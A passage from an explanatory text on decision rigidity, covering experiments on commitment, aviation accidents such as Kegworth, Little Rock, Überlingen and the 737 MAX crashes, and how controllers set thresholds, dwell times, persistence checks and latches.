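Making a choice can reduce people's sensitivity to later evidence even when nobody's reputation is at stake. Bronfman and colleagues, in *Decisions Reduce Sensitivity to Subsequent Information* (2015), showed people a run of numbers, paused, showed them a second run, and asked for the average of them all. During the pause, people either had to judge whether the average so far was high or low, or just pressed a key. When they had made a judgement, they gave the second run less weight and their estimates were less accurate than when they had only pressed a key.

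The experimenters tested whether a choice pushes the person's running total towards the chosen side or reduces the effect of all later evidence. The second explanation fitted the data better. In a similar task, Talluri and colleagues (2018) found a more selective effect, in which people gave more weight to later evidence that agreed with their choice than to evidence against it. An agent that discounts all later evidence is slow to learn anything new, while one that favours agreeing evidence can become more confident as mixed evidence arrives.

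Recordings from rats suggest what such a change might look like in the brain. In *Transitions in Dynamical Regime and Neural Mode During Perceptual Decisions* (2025), Luo, Kim and colleagues played clicks to a rat's left and right and rewarded it for turning to the side with more clicks. They recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a region deeper in the brain. At first, the clicks largely drove the neural activity. Then the activity switched abruptly to a pattern that mostly sustained itself. The switch came at different times in different trials, and the researchers could estimate its timing from the neural activity alone. Only clicks before the switch affected which way the rat turned.

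These trials lasted about a second, and a rat that has nearly finished listening loses little by ignoring the last clicks. Resulaj and colleagues showed in *Changes of Mind in Decision-Making* (2009) that people can reverse a movement after starting it, so commitment in the brain isn't always final. These experiments are weak evidence about why a crew keeps to a diagnosis for an hour, during which it could deliberately reopen the question many times.

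### Fixation and cognitive lockup

Véronique De Keyser and David Woods studied this longer kind of failure in people running complex equipment and found three patterns, each calling for a different intervention. In "this and nothing else", the operator needs another option. In "everything but that", someone has to question the assumption behind all the operator's hypotheses. In "everything is O.K.", the operator needs a reason to look again.

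Woods and colleagues also describe garden-path problems, which encourage fixation. Early cues strongly suggest a plausible but wrong answer, and later cues, which are usually weaker, point to the right one. A competent person then goes wrong by using a method that works for most problems. People may also fail to think of the right explanation even though they know it, or may prefer a single cause for all the symptoms when there are two.

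In supervisory control, where a person monitors an automatic process and steps in when something goes wrong, this rigidity is usually called cognitive lockup. Neville Moray and Ihor Rotenberg (1989) recorded the eye movements of people supervising a simulated industrial plant. When a second fault occurred while participants were working on a first, they tended to deal with the faults one after the other and were slow to act on the second. Finishing a nearly complete repair first can be reasonable because it avoids the time and effort of switching, so this behavior is rigidity only when the second fault is urgent enough to justify the interruption.

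Alarms don't necessarily help a fixated operator revise a decision. In a paper in the proceedings of the *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control*, edited by Johnson (2002), Machteld van der Vlugt and Peter Wieringa point out that an alarm signals a problem in the machine, not the operator's failure to reconsider. The fixated operators whom De Keyser and Woods observed rejected advice as well as low-level alarms. Van der Vlugt and Wieringa also doubt that overload explains fixation, since people sometimes become fixated in simple situations. They suggest that anyone trying to help should first work out why the operator's behaviour makes sense to the operator. They had not tested this idea, which they took from a theory of human relationships. An intervention there may take weeks, whereas a pilot may have only minutes.

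### Kegworth, January 1989

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 was climbing on its way from London to Belfast when a fan blade broke in the left engine. The aircraft shook and the pilots smelled smoke. When the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer began to say the left, then said the right. The captain told him to throttle the right engine back.

The shaking and the smell soon lessened, which the pilots took as confirmation that the right engine was the damaged one. But before throttling it back, they had disconnected the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically and had been commanding more power from the damaged left engine for the climb. With the autothrottle off, the left engine settled at a slightly lower speed and ran more smoothly. About two minutes after the shaking began, the crew shut down the healthy right engine.

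The pilots treated the drop in vibration as strong evidence that the right engine was faulty. If they began with a 60% probability that it was, and thought the drop was nine times as likely if it was faulty as if it wasn't (a likelihood ratio of 9), their probability would have risen to 93%. But disconnecting the autothrottle would have calmed the left engine anyway, so the true ratio was probably close to 1, and the probability should have stayed near 60%.

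Other evidence pointed to the left engine. Its vibration gauge stayed at its maximum for several minutes, but the gauge was small, pilots had learned to distrust similar gauges on older aircraft, and neither pilot remembered noticing it. Passengers and cabin crew who had seen flames or sparks from the left engine heard the captain announce a problem with the right one, but nobody told him about the discrepancy. During the descent he began to review the symptoms with the first officer, but a radio message interrupted him and he did not finish.

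The left engine seemed to run normally at low power during the descent, but it failed when the crew increased power on the final approach to East Midlands Airport. The aircraft crashed beside a motorway near the village of Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

Kegworth only partly meets the five tests for decision rigidity, although textbooks often use it as an example of fixation. The pilots' first diagnosis was hasty, and much of the evidence against it never reached them. Their clearest failure to revise was not finishing their review while they could still have tried to restart the working engine they had shut down.

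### Plan continuation in the cockpit

The Kegworth pilots misdiagnosed the problem, but a crew can also understand a situation fairly well and still keep to a plan that no longer suits it. On 1 June 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 was approaching Little Rock, Arkansas, as thunderstorms reached the airport. The pilots received worsening wind reports. NASA (2009) noted that the crew discussed whether it was legal to land but not whether to continue the approach. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and the captain and ten passengers died.

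Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, divide a pilot's decision into assessing the situation and choosing a course of action. They suggest four reasons why crews continue with their original plan when another would be more prudent. The cues may be ambiguous, especially if conditions worsen gradually. The crew may underestimate the risk because similar flights ended well. Safety may conflict with punctuality, fuel costs or the opinion of other pilots. And under stress, the crew may not think through the plan's consequences.

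A captain who diverts to another airport has to justify a delay that everyone will notice, which is harder when the evidence is unclear. Orasanu and Martin also ask whether pilots see a diversion as a loss. In experiments on choices between gambles, people took more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

Competing goals are part of ordinary flying. In a survey for *Risk Perception*, Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002) asked airline pilots what came to mind when they thought about risk at work, and 79% of the answers concerned physical safety. But the same pilots said that productivity, economic and professional risks came up more often in their routine decisions. Pilots may therefore get much more practice at protecting the schedule than at giving it up.

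An analysis of 19 airline accidents published by the Flight Safety Foundation identified plan continuation as one of the two most common themes. It concluded that other skilled pilots who knew only what those crews knew would be vulnerable to similar errors. Some writers instead explain plan continuation by the pilot's character. In *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes*, Rosser (2025) argues that the Little Rock crew continued because they believed they were invulnerable. His main evidence for this belief is that they continued, so the belief doesn't explain much. The crew were tired and running late, and their dispatcher had suggested hurrying to arrive before the storms.

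### Where the 75% comes from

Articles on flying often give a figure for plan continuation errors. Minnesota Flyer's *Did you know* (2019) reports that they made up about 75% of the tactical decision errors that led to accidents investigated by the NTSB. The item comes from a 2016 handbook, which cites a 2001 chapter by Orasanu, Martin and Davison. The chapter classified errors from the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994).

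Of 293 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, the NTSB had conducted major investigations of 75 and had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor in 37. In those 37 it counted 302 errors, including 51 tactical decision errors in 25 accidents.

Orasanu and colleagues write that tactical decision errors contributed to about two-thirds of the accidents and that about three-quarters "of these" were plan continuation errors. That means about 38 of 51 errors or about 19 of 25 accidents, depending on which "these" refers to. Either way, the figure covers a few dozen events at most, all from a sample of accidents in which the NTSB had already faulted the crew. The NTSB did not report this proportion. Its nearest category was a captain's failure to abandon an approach, which accounted for 16 errors in 10 accidents.

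The figure also can't show how dangerous it is to continue. Orasanu and Martin acknowledge in a note that nobody knows how often pilots continued in very similar circumstances without harm. Let *c* be the share of crews who continue in some kind of situation, and *s* the share of the accidents in that situation that follow a decision to continue. The risk of continuing, relative to the risk of changing the plan, is

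*s*(1 − *c*) / [(1 − *s*)*c*]

Suppose that *s* is 75%. If half of all crews continue, continuing is three times as risky as changing the plan. If three-quarters continue, the risks are equal. If 90% continue, continuing is a third as risky as changing it, even though continuing precedes most of the accidents.

Orasanu and colleagues cite an analysis in which 62% of bad-weather accidents in private, charter and commuter flying involved plan continuation, but that too is a share of accidents and leaves out flights that ended safely. They also cite a more useful study of how pilots responded to thunderstorms, which included safe flights. The closer pilots were to the airport, the more likely they were to fly through a storm instead of around it. This shows that pilots are less willing to change course near their destination, but not how much of that change is a mistake, because they also have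 less room there to go around a storm.

### Conditions for abandoning an approach

Airlines try to reduce how much a crew must decide during a landing approach by setting rules in advance. They choose points on the approach, such as 500 feet above the ground, at which the aircraft's speed, rate of descent and configuration must be within stated limits. If any is outside its limits, the approach is unstable and the crew should go around, which means climbing away to try again or land elsewhere.

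A rule like this addresses several causes of rigidity. The airline sets the limits before any crew has an approach to defend, so the crew doesn't have to add up ambiguous cues while busy. The rule also makes inaction easier to notice. The NTSB observed that a colleague's failure to act is hard to challenge because there may be no clear signal that it is time to speak. The rule gives the other pilot a set time to speak, at 500 feet, and a specific number to call out.

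Crews mostly ignore the rule that they should go around when an approach is unstable. *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?* (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2013) reports that 97% of unstable approaches do not lead to a go-around. In the NTSB's sample, eight of the 16 failures to go around involved an unstable approach, and in two accidents the captain passed more than one of the set checkpoints outside the limits. On a Southwest Airlines flight that overran the runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000, the crew had calculated a touchdown speed of 138 knots but, according to Rosser, touched down at 180.

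Smith and colleagues say that this failure to go around is the leading cause of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of a runway. The claim is plausible, because a crew that goes around cannot overrun the runway on that attempt. But going around is also risky, since the crew must suddenly apply high power and start climbing while close to the ground, often without recent practice. The Flight Safety Foundation said in its 2017 final report that about one in ten reported go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome. The limits are too strict if abandoning every unstable approach would cause more harm than it prevented.

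Low compliance also weakens the rule, because most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing and each one gives the crew another reason to think the limits don't matter. An airline that finds its crews ignoring a limit can enforce it or change it to match the conditions in which continuing is dangerous. If it does neither, pilots learn to treat the limit as a formality.

### Bringing in someone else

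The pilot who isn't flying is supposed to catch the flying pilot's mistakes. In the NTSB's sample, nobody challenged 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors. These errors made up 22% of all primary errors but 40% of those that went unchallenged. The records could not show whether the second pilot missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet.

Captains were flying the aircraft in more than 80% of these accidents, although captains and first officers normally take turns. A captain who is flying has less attention for the decision. In a NASA simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying than when the first officer was. A first officer may also find it harder to question a captain's plan than to point out a forgotten switch. The NTSB drew no firm conclusion from the imbalance, but unlike the 75% figure, it can be compared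 with ordinary flights.

A crew member who questions a plan may still fail to change it. During an approach to Lubbock, Texas, in icing conditions, the flaps on an Empire Airlines aircraft extended unevenly and a stall warning sounded. The first officer, who was flying, asked the captain whether she should go around. He told her to keep descending, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway. Rosser attributes her compliance to an attitude of resignation. A more practical response is the rule some airlines have that either pilot's call to go around is binding, which would have let her abandon the approach without persuading the captain.

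Woods and colleagues report that breaking a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh view of the situation. At Three Mile Island, a newcomer may have suggested closing the block valve. An organisation can get a fresh view by bringing in a person with a different background, or by having some team members assess the situation separately before they hear the others' conclusion. The reviewer needs the original readings, because a summary from the crew would pass on the crew's interpretation. In the Macondo case, the engineer in Houston heard that the crew had resolved the problem with their test.

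Assigning someone to argue against the plan is less reliable than having a member who sincerely disagrees with it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared groups with each kind of dissenter and found that sincere dissent produced more original thinking. People may discount an objection if they know the speaker was told to make it.

Reviews can also discourage people from reporting trouble. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank that gave risky loans extra monitoring or a new manager. These measures helped limit further commitment to bad borrowers, but loan officers became reluctant to put borrowers in the category that triggered them. A review that starts automatically when a measurement crosses a limit is harder to avoid than one that depends on the decision-maker admitting a problem.

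### Asking what a wrong diagnosis would look like

A crew without an outside reviewer can still ask what they would expect to see if they were wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a similar question in *Considering the Opposite* (1984) by giving supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Normally, each side accepts the studies it likes, criticises the others, and ends up more convinced. Telling people to be fair made little difference. Most of the bias disappeared when they were asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

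General advice to keep an open mind is a poor procedure. A useful procedure has people ask a question that leads to a prediction a reading can contradict. At Kegworth, the pilots could have asked whether the vibration might have dropped even if the left engine was the faulty one. They might not have known about the autothrottle's effect, but they could have briefly reduced power on the left engine too, or compared the two vibration gauges. If the left engine was healthy, reducing its power should not have changed any remaining vibration.

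More elaborate versions of this method don't necessarily work better. Intelligence agencies teach a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists several explanations and marks in a table how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested it with professional analysts and found no clear improvement in their judgement. Filling in the table may distract analysts from the one observation that would distinguish between the leading explanations.

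### V1, a commitment set in advance

All these procedures make it easier to abandon a plan, but during take-off pilots need one that makes it harder. Before each flight, the crew works out a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. It is the highest speed at which they can start to brake and still stop on the runway. It must also be high enough that the aircraft can take off safely on its remaining power if an engine fails at that speed. The crew can stop for a serious fault below V1, but above it they continue unless the aircraft can't fly.

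The reason is that the room to stop disappears quickly. Suppose an aircraft reaches V1 at 75 m/s (146 knots), is accelerating at 2 m/s², and can brake at 3 m/s². If the crew brakes at V1, the aircraft stops in about 940 m. If they take another two seconds to decide, it covers 154 m and speeds up to 79 m/s before slowing, so it needs nearly 1,200 m in all. If the runway were only long enough for the first stop, the aircraft would go off the end at about 39 m/s, or 140 km/h.

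The *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry produced in the early 1990s, shows what happened when crews stopped take-offs late. Between 1959 and 1990, crews rejected about 76,000 of roughly 230 million airliner take-offs. Of these rejected take-offs, 74 ended in an overrun that counted as an accident or serious incident, and more than 400 people died. Over half of the 74 crews had begun to stop after V1. Only about a quarter of the overruns involved a loss of engine power. According to the aid, crews could have avoided more than half of the 74 overruns by continuing the take-off.

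Unlike the 75% figure, these figures come with a count of stops that ended safely. About one rejected take-off in a thousand led to an overrun, but only about 2% of rejections, or some 1,500, began above 120 knots. If nearly all the overruns came from that group, a high-speed stop had roughly a one in 20 chance of ending in an overrun. The judgement in the aid about what would have happened otherwise still relies partly on hindsight. A full comparison would also need the number of crews who continued with similar faults and how many of them crashed.

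The rule for V1, the takeoff decision speed, still takes evidence into account, but the crew weighs it beforehand, when they can do so calmly. The rule also reflects the fact that a fault that justifies stopping at 60 knots may not justify it at 140. Many airlines have the captain take a hand off the thrust levers at V1, so that a startled pilot is less likely to pull them back by reflex. This makes the commitment part of the routine, whereas the limits for an unstable approach depend on the crew's willingness to act on them.

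The exception for an aircraft that can't fly matters too. In March 2017, a charter airliner carrying 116 people accelerated past V1, the speed after which pilots are meant to continue the take-off, at Willow Run Airport in Michigan. When the captain pulled back on the controls, the nose didn't rise. Wind had damaged the elevator, the tail surface that raises the nose, while the aircraft was parked, and the crew's normal checks could not have revealed the damage. The captain rejected the take-off. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, but everyone survived and only one person was hurt. The rule to continue after V1 applies only if the aircraft can fly, and the captain had strong evidence that it couldn't when the nose didn't rise.

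## Setting thresholds and delays in a controller

The captain at Willow Run could make an exception to the rule about V1, but an automatic controller can make only the exceptions its designer programmed. The designer must decide in advance how strong a signal must be and how long it must last before the controller changes its decision, and how long the controller must then wait before changing it again. Settings that prevent false revision usually increase revision delay.

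### Four ways to stop chattering

Chattering comes from using a single threshold, as with the boiler whose thermometer wavered by a tenth of a degree around 20. A better thermometer would not completely stop the chattering, because the boiler's own heat also pushes the temperature back across the threshold.

Hysteresis replaces the single threshold with two. The boiler might start below 19.5 degrees and stop above 20.5. A measurement error of a tenth of a degree cannot cross a gap of a whole degree, so each switch now requires a real change in temperature. The slower the temperature changes, the longer the resulting delay. In a room that loses one degree an hour, the boiler starts half an hour after the temperature falls below 20. If someone opens a window and the room loses a degree every two minutes, the boiler starts after one minute.

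A minimum dwell time makes the controller stay in a mode for a set period after each switch. If new evidence arrives just after a switch, the controller must wait the whole period before acting on it, but it can act immediately on evidence that arrives after the period ends. The average delay can therefore look negligible in a log of normal operation, even though the worst-case delay is the full dwell time.

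A persistence check makes the controller wait until a signal has appeared a set number of times in a row. This delays every change that depends on the signal, including urgent ones.

A latch holds a state until someone or something resets it. For example, a factory machine stays off after the operator presses and releases its emergency stop button. A latch takes effect immediately and can last for any length of time. A latch that kept the Cruise robotaxi still until remote staff had looked at the scene would have prevented the dragging.

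A designer can often tell from the controller's log whether a setting is wrong.

| Device | Sign that it is too weak | Sign that it is too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | The controller switches back and forth faster than the measured quantity can really change | Harm builds up while the reading sits between the two thresholds |
| Dwell time | The controller repeatedly switches back as soon as the timer runs out | Steady evidence for a switch waits a long time for the timer |
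| Persistence check | The controller acts, and the next few readings show nothing there | Real events become unavoidable before the count is complete |
| Latch | The machine restarts while the hazard is still present | Operators reset it out of habit, without checking |

### A persistence check in numbers

A hypothetical vehicle has a sensor that gives 10 readings a second, or 36,000 an hour. On a clear road, each reading has an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm. If the vehicle acted on every alarm, it would act on 360 false alarms an hour on average.

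Now suppose the vehicle requires three alarms in a row. The chance that three given readings are all false alarms is 0.01³, or one in a million, which gives about 0.036 false alarms an hour, or one every 28 hours. Waiting for two more readings after the first adds 0.2 s. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 4 m in that time.

The delay can be longer, because the sensor sometimes misses a real hazard. If each reading detects the hazard 90% of the time, the first three readings all detect it 73% of the time (0.9³). Any missed reading restarts the count. A rule that requires any three alarms out of four readings allows one miss. It triggers within four readings 95% of the time, compared with 80% for three in a row, but false alarms rise to about 0.11 an hour.

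The right number of readings also depends on how common hazards are. Suppose a real hazard appears once every ten hours, or once in 360,000 readings, and each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90 (90% divided by 1%). The probability of a hazard is about 0.02% after one alarm, 2.2% after two, and 67% after three. With the braking threshold of just under 1% from the earlier example, two alarms justify braking. The vehicle should wait for a third only while it would still have time to stop after another reading.

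All these figures assume that the errors are independent. A reflection from a metal sign might last half a second, which covers five consecutive readings. If the same 360 false readings an hour arrive in 72 bursts of five, every burst passes the three-in-a-row check and causes a false alarm. That is 2,000 times as many false alarms as the designer calculated. Requiring six alarms in a row would reject those bursts, but it would add 0.5 s, or 10 m, and would succeed at the first attempt only 53% of the time. Before choosing a count, a designer needs to measure how long the sensor's errors last as well as how often they occur.

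### Why stable modes can be unstable together

Besides causing wear, switching between modes makes an error grow without limit in some systems, even though every mode would remove the error if the controller left it running.

Suppose a drone has two autopilot modes. Each one brings the drone back on course, but just after a switch the drone may swing wider, because the new mode starts from the position and speed that the old one left. Say the error can triple at each switch and then halves every second. If the autopilot switches once a second, each cycle can multiply the error by 3/2, so after ten cycles it can be 58 times as large. If it switches every two seconds instead, each cycle multiplies the error by at most 3/4, and less than 6% remains after ten cycles.

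Control engineers make this argument with Lyapunov functions, which are measures of error that shrink steadily while a given mode is running. Suppose that the measure can grow by at most a factor μ at a switch and shrinks in proportion to e^(−λ*t*) between switches. The error then dies away overall if the time τ between switches satisfies

μe^(−λτ) < 1, which is the same as τ > ln μ / λ

For the drone, μ is 3 and λ is 0.69 per second, so the autopilot should stay in each mode for more than 1.6 seconds.

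*A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits this use of dwell time to Stephen Morse and João Hespanha. For a finite set of stable linear modes, a long enough dwell time makes every permitted sequence of switches stable. Hespanha and Morse relaxed the condition in 1999 by setting a minimum for the average time between switches. A controller can then make a few quick switches if it compensates by switching less often at other times.

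A system can be stable with a certain minimum dwell time but not with the same average dwell time. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives an example. The formula above is safe for both conditions, but a designer who has shown by another method that a minimum of two seconds between switches is safe can't assume that an average of two seconds is safe too.

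The theorem shows that the error will die away, but the controller measures that error from a target someone has already chosen. The theorem therefore does not cover a mode that is wrong for the situation. A cruise control that holds 100 km/h towards a queue of stopped cars is stable. A longer dwell time would satisfy the theorem more easily, but it would also keep the car in the wrong mode for longer.

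The theorem therefore sets a lower limit on the dwell time, and the last useful moment sets an upper one. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no dwell time will work, and the designer has to change the modes so that switching disturbs the system less, or let an emergency action bypass the timer. One extra switch into a stable mode does no lasting harm if the controller then stays there.

### The collision over Überlingen

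The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence against collisions between aircraft. Each aircraft's unit receives the altitudes of nearby aircraft and measures their distance. When two equipped aircraft get too close, their units coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS then has to decide whether to keep or reverse those advisories.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the same crew received a TCAS instruction to climb. The table is based on the BFU's official *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

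| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller starts telling the crew to descend | Flying level |
| 36 | TCAS says "climb" as the crew begins to descend | TCAS says "descend", and the crew soon complies |
| 24 | Descending at about 1,400 feet a minute | Descending at about 1,200 feet a minute |
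| 22 | Descending at about 1,900 feet a minute | TCAS says "increase descent" |
| 8 | TCAS says "increase climb" | Descending at about 2,450 feet a minute |
| 0 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had heard the conflicting instructions. The copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and the instructor in command answered that the air traffic controller was guiding them down. Their manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory, but also described the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision. The BFU criticised the international rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory.

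TCAS also kept to a failing decision. Both aircraft carried version 7, which could reverse an advisory, but neither unit did. Each strengthened its original advisory. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's unit issued an advisory to climb faster, although the aircraft had been descending for half a minute.

*SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), a study for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, describes two weaknesses in the reversal logic. When a unit checked whether its advisory still worked, it assumed that its own pilots were following the advisory. And only the unit on the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start a reversal, while the other unit could only follow. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, adds that version 7.0 could fail to reverse when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

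These rules combined badly at Überlingen. According to the codes in BFU's report, the Tupolev had the lower address, so only its unit could have started a reversal. But that unit was predicting the outcome as though the Tupolev were climbing. The Boeing's unit was tracking the Tupolev's descent but could not start a reversal.

The evidence came in time to help. TCAS is designed for pilots to respond within five seconds, and 12 seconds after the advisory the Tupolev was descending at 1,400 feet a minute. A rough calculation shows how long a reversal would have been useful. It assumes that the Boeing's pilots would have taken five seconds to respond, then pulled up at a quarter of a g into an ordinary climb, while the Tupolev descended as it did. A reversal 22 seconds before the collision would have added about 900 feet of separation, and one 12 seconds before would still have added about 200.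 A reversal would thus still have helped well after the Tupolev's descent was obvious, so the pair of TCAS units meets the five tests for decision rigidity.

### Changing the reversal logic

Reversing an instruction to climb or descend can also cause harm, because pilots need time to carry out the reversal and may lose trust in a system that contradicts itself. Chabert found that version 7.0 of TCAS II, the aircraft collision avoidance system, sometimes reversed its instructions when both crews were already following them, which reduced the distance between the aircraft. The logic therefore reversed too readily in some encounters and not readily enough in others.

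The proposed change, CP112E, treats these cases separately. It makes a reversal easier when two aircraft are close in altitude and both are climbing or descending. The unit checks whether its own aircraft is moving against the advisory and monitors the predicted vertical distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The second check gets around the rule that only one aircraft can start a reversal. When an advisory requires the aircraft to cross altitudes, CP112E makes a reversal harder, to give the unit time to determine whether the crews are complying.

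Chabert tested the change on two sets of simulated encounters. The table gives the risk of a near mid-air collision with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it.

| Situation | International model, before and after | European model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews obey | 1.1%, 1.0% | 2.3%, 2.3% |
| One crew does not obey | 11.0%, 7.0% | 19.0%, 16.8% |
| Other aircraft has no TCAS | 9.9%, 9.3% | 12.7%, 12.5% |

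The change improved the response when a crew disobeyed an advisory, and it caused no new near-collisions in the simulations. In the European model, however, one disobedient crew raised the risk about eightfold, and the new logic removed only about an eighth of that increase. Getting crews to follow the advisories would have prevented much more of the risk.

Engineers had identified the weakness in early 2000 and developed a first correction that year, two years before the collision. The correction would have worked in only about half of the relevant encounters and performed badly in one group of American simulations, so further testing was justified. But the process took many years. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) describes the improved logic in version 7.1, which allows reversals within 100 feet. A European proposal reported by FlightGlobal gave operators until December 2015 to fit it to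 existing aircraft.

Similar failures had occurred outside Überlingen. MITRE, an American research organisation that worked on TCAS, knew of 12 incidents involving this weakness, most of them found by monitoring programmes. Such incidents turned up wherever there was a monitoring programme, so a low count from an airspace without one was poor evidence that the logic worked there.

### Putting a price on a reversal

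ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, handles reversals differently. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how engineers replaced the hand-written rules with a table that a computer calculates in advance. The engineers give the computer a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to move and a penalty for each bad outcome. The penalty is very high for a near mid-air collision and small for issuing an advisory. There are also penalties for reversing an advisory and for asking the crew to climb or descend faster.

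The computer starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. For each combination of positions, speeds and current advisory, it compares the expected penalty of every available action, including doing nothing. This is the method used earlier to find the best braking threshold at 45 m, applied to up to 10 million situations. In flight, the system updates its estimate once a second and looks up the best action.

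Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near-collision and 100 to a reversal. A reversal is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. With 20 seconds left, it might lower the probability from 30% to 5%, which would reduce the expected penalty from a near-collision by 2,500 and add only 100 for the reversal. With six seconds left, pilots may have no time to respond. The reversal would then add the same 100 for almost no benefit, so the calculation would reject it.

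The penalty for reversing an advisory also affects the first advisory. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the best action in a simplified version of the model is sometimes to wait and see which one ends up higher. An immediate advisory would have roughly an even chance of being wrong, and reversing it would add a penalty. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS, which had no such delay.

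In simulations, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and the number of alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. But it issued 38% more advisories when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, because the engineers had left those approaches out of the model. The calculated table is optimal only for the model and costs that the engineers supply.

Engineers can't measure the harm from a reversal as directly as they can measure brake wear. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that engineers first optimised the system for safety and fewer alerts, then tuned it to suit pilots and operations. The penalty for a reversal is therefore partly a setting that they adjust until the system's behaviour seems acceptable. An explicit penalty is still easier to examine than a rule such as "never reverse within 100 feet", because an engineer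 can double the penalty, recalculate the table, and see which encounters end differently.

### MCAS and the repeated command

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed a dangerously high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had one such sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

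On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off West Java, Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. According to Bellamy (2019), who summarises the official report, mechanics had fitted a repaired sensor with a 21-degree error. Fortune (2018) reported that the captain's sensor read more than 20 degrees higher than the copilot's. Only the captain's control column was shaking, which is the warning that an aircraft is about to stall.

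MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose. The pilots used their trim switches to move it back. MCAS then paused for five seconds and, because the reading was still high, pushed the nose down again. AirInsight, also drawing on the official report, reports 26 activations. Fortune earlier gave a figure of more than 30, but it counted movements of the trim system, some of which MCAS may not have caused.

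The five tests apply here to the whole aircraft, as they did to Uber's test vehicle. The aircraft's systems received evidence from the second sensor that the first might be wrong, but MCAS did not use it. The pilots' repeated corrections were also evidence of a faulty sensor, because pilots are much less likely to keep pulling the nose up if it is already dangerously high. Suppose that a correction is nine times as probable with a faulty sensor as in a real emergency, and that the two explanations start out equally likely. Two corrections would then raise the odds of a faulty sensor to 81 to 1 if they were independent. The true odds would be lower, because the same pilots made both corrections. But MCAS only paused after each correction, then started again as if the pilots had not made it.

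Most methods for preventing chattering would not have protected against this error. No sensible hysteresis gap would be wide enough to absorb a 21-degree error. A persistence check would have accepted the sensor's readings whether it required three of them or 300, because the sensor was consistently wrong throughout the flight. A longer pause between commands would have given the pilots more time but would not have removed the cause.

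Comparing the two sensors would have helped. A controller cannot tell from two conflicting readings which sensor is wrong, but the conflict means it lacks good evidence for pushing the nose down. How it should respond depends on which action is safer by default. MCAS existed for unusual flight conditions, so switching it off would have left the pilots with an aircraft they could fly normally.

A latch that disabled MCAS after the pilots opposed it would also have helped. According to AirInsight, MCAS also pushed the nose down several times on the aircraft's previous flight, until the captain switched off the automatic trim, which had the same effect as a latch. The crew of Flight 610 did not do this. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report, examines the assumptions made during certification about how quickly pilots would recognise and respond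 to such a failure. A design that relies on pilots to disable the system works only if they can identify the fault while dealing with several misleading warnings.

On 10 March 2019, with MCAS still unchanged, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the aircraft's left sensor began giving false values ten seconds after the nose lifted for take-off. The crew had increasing difficulty opposing MCAS and were eventually unable to do so.

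Boeing then redesigned the function. According to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree. It activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always override its maximum command with the control column. Comparing the sensors improves the evidence, and the single activation acts as a latch. The limit on the command reduces the harm if the decision is still wrong, which could happen if both sensors fail in the same way. However, a single failed sensor can now disable MCAS when the aircraft needs it.

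### The order in which to set the parameters

A designer should start with the last useful moment, because it determines how long the controller can delay. In the earlier braking example, the vehicle detected a hazard 45 m away and had 0.82 s before it had to start braking. If its brakes take 0.3 s to respond, 0.52 s remains for all the checks and timers together.

1. **Find the last useful moment.** Calculate it for each serious harm, under the worst conditions in which the controller will operate. Subtract the time that the brakes, motors or people need to respond.
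2. **Set the evidence threshold.** Derive it from the cost of each mistake, as in the formula for revision. If the controller will get another reading in time, it can demand more evidence now.
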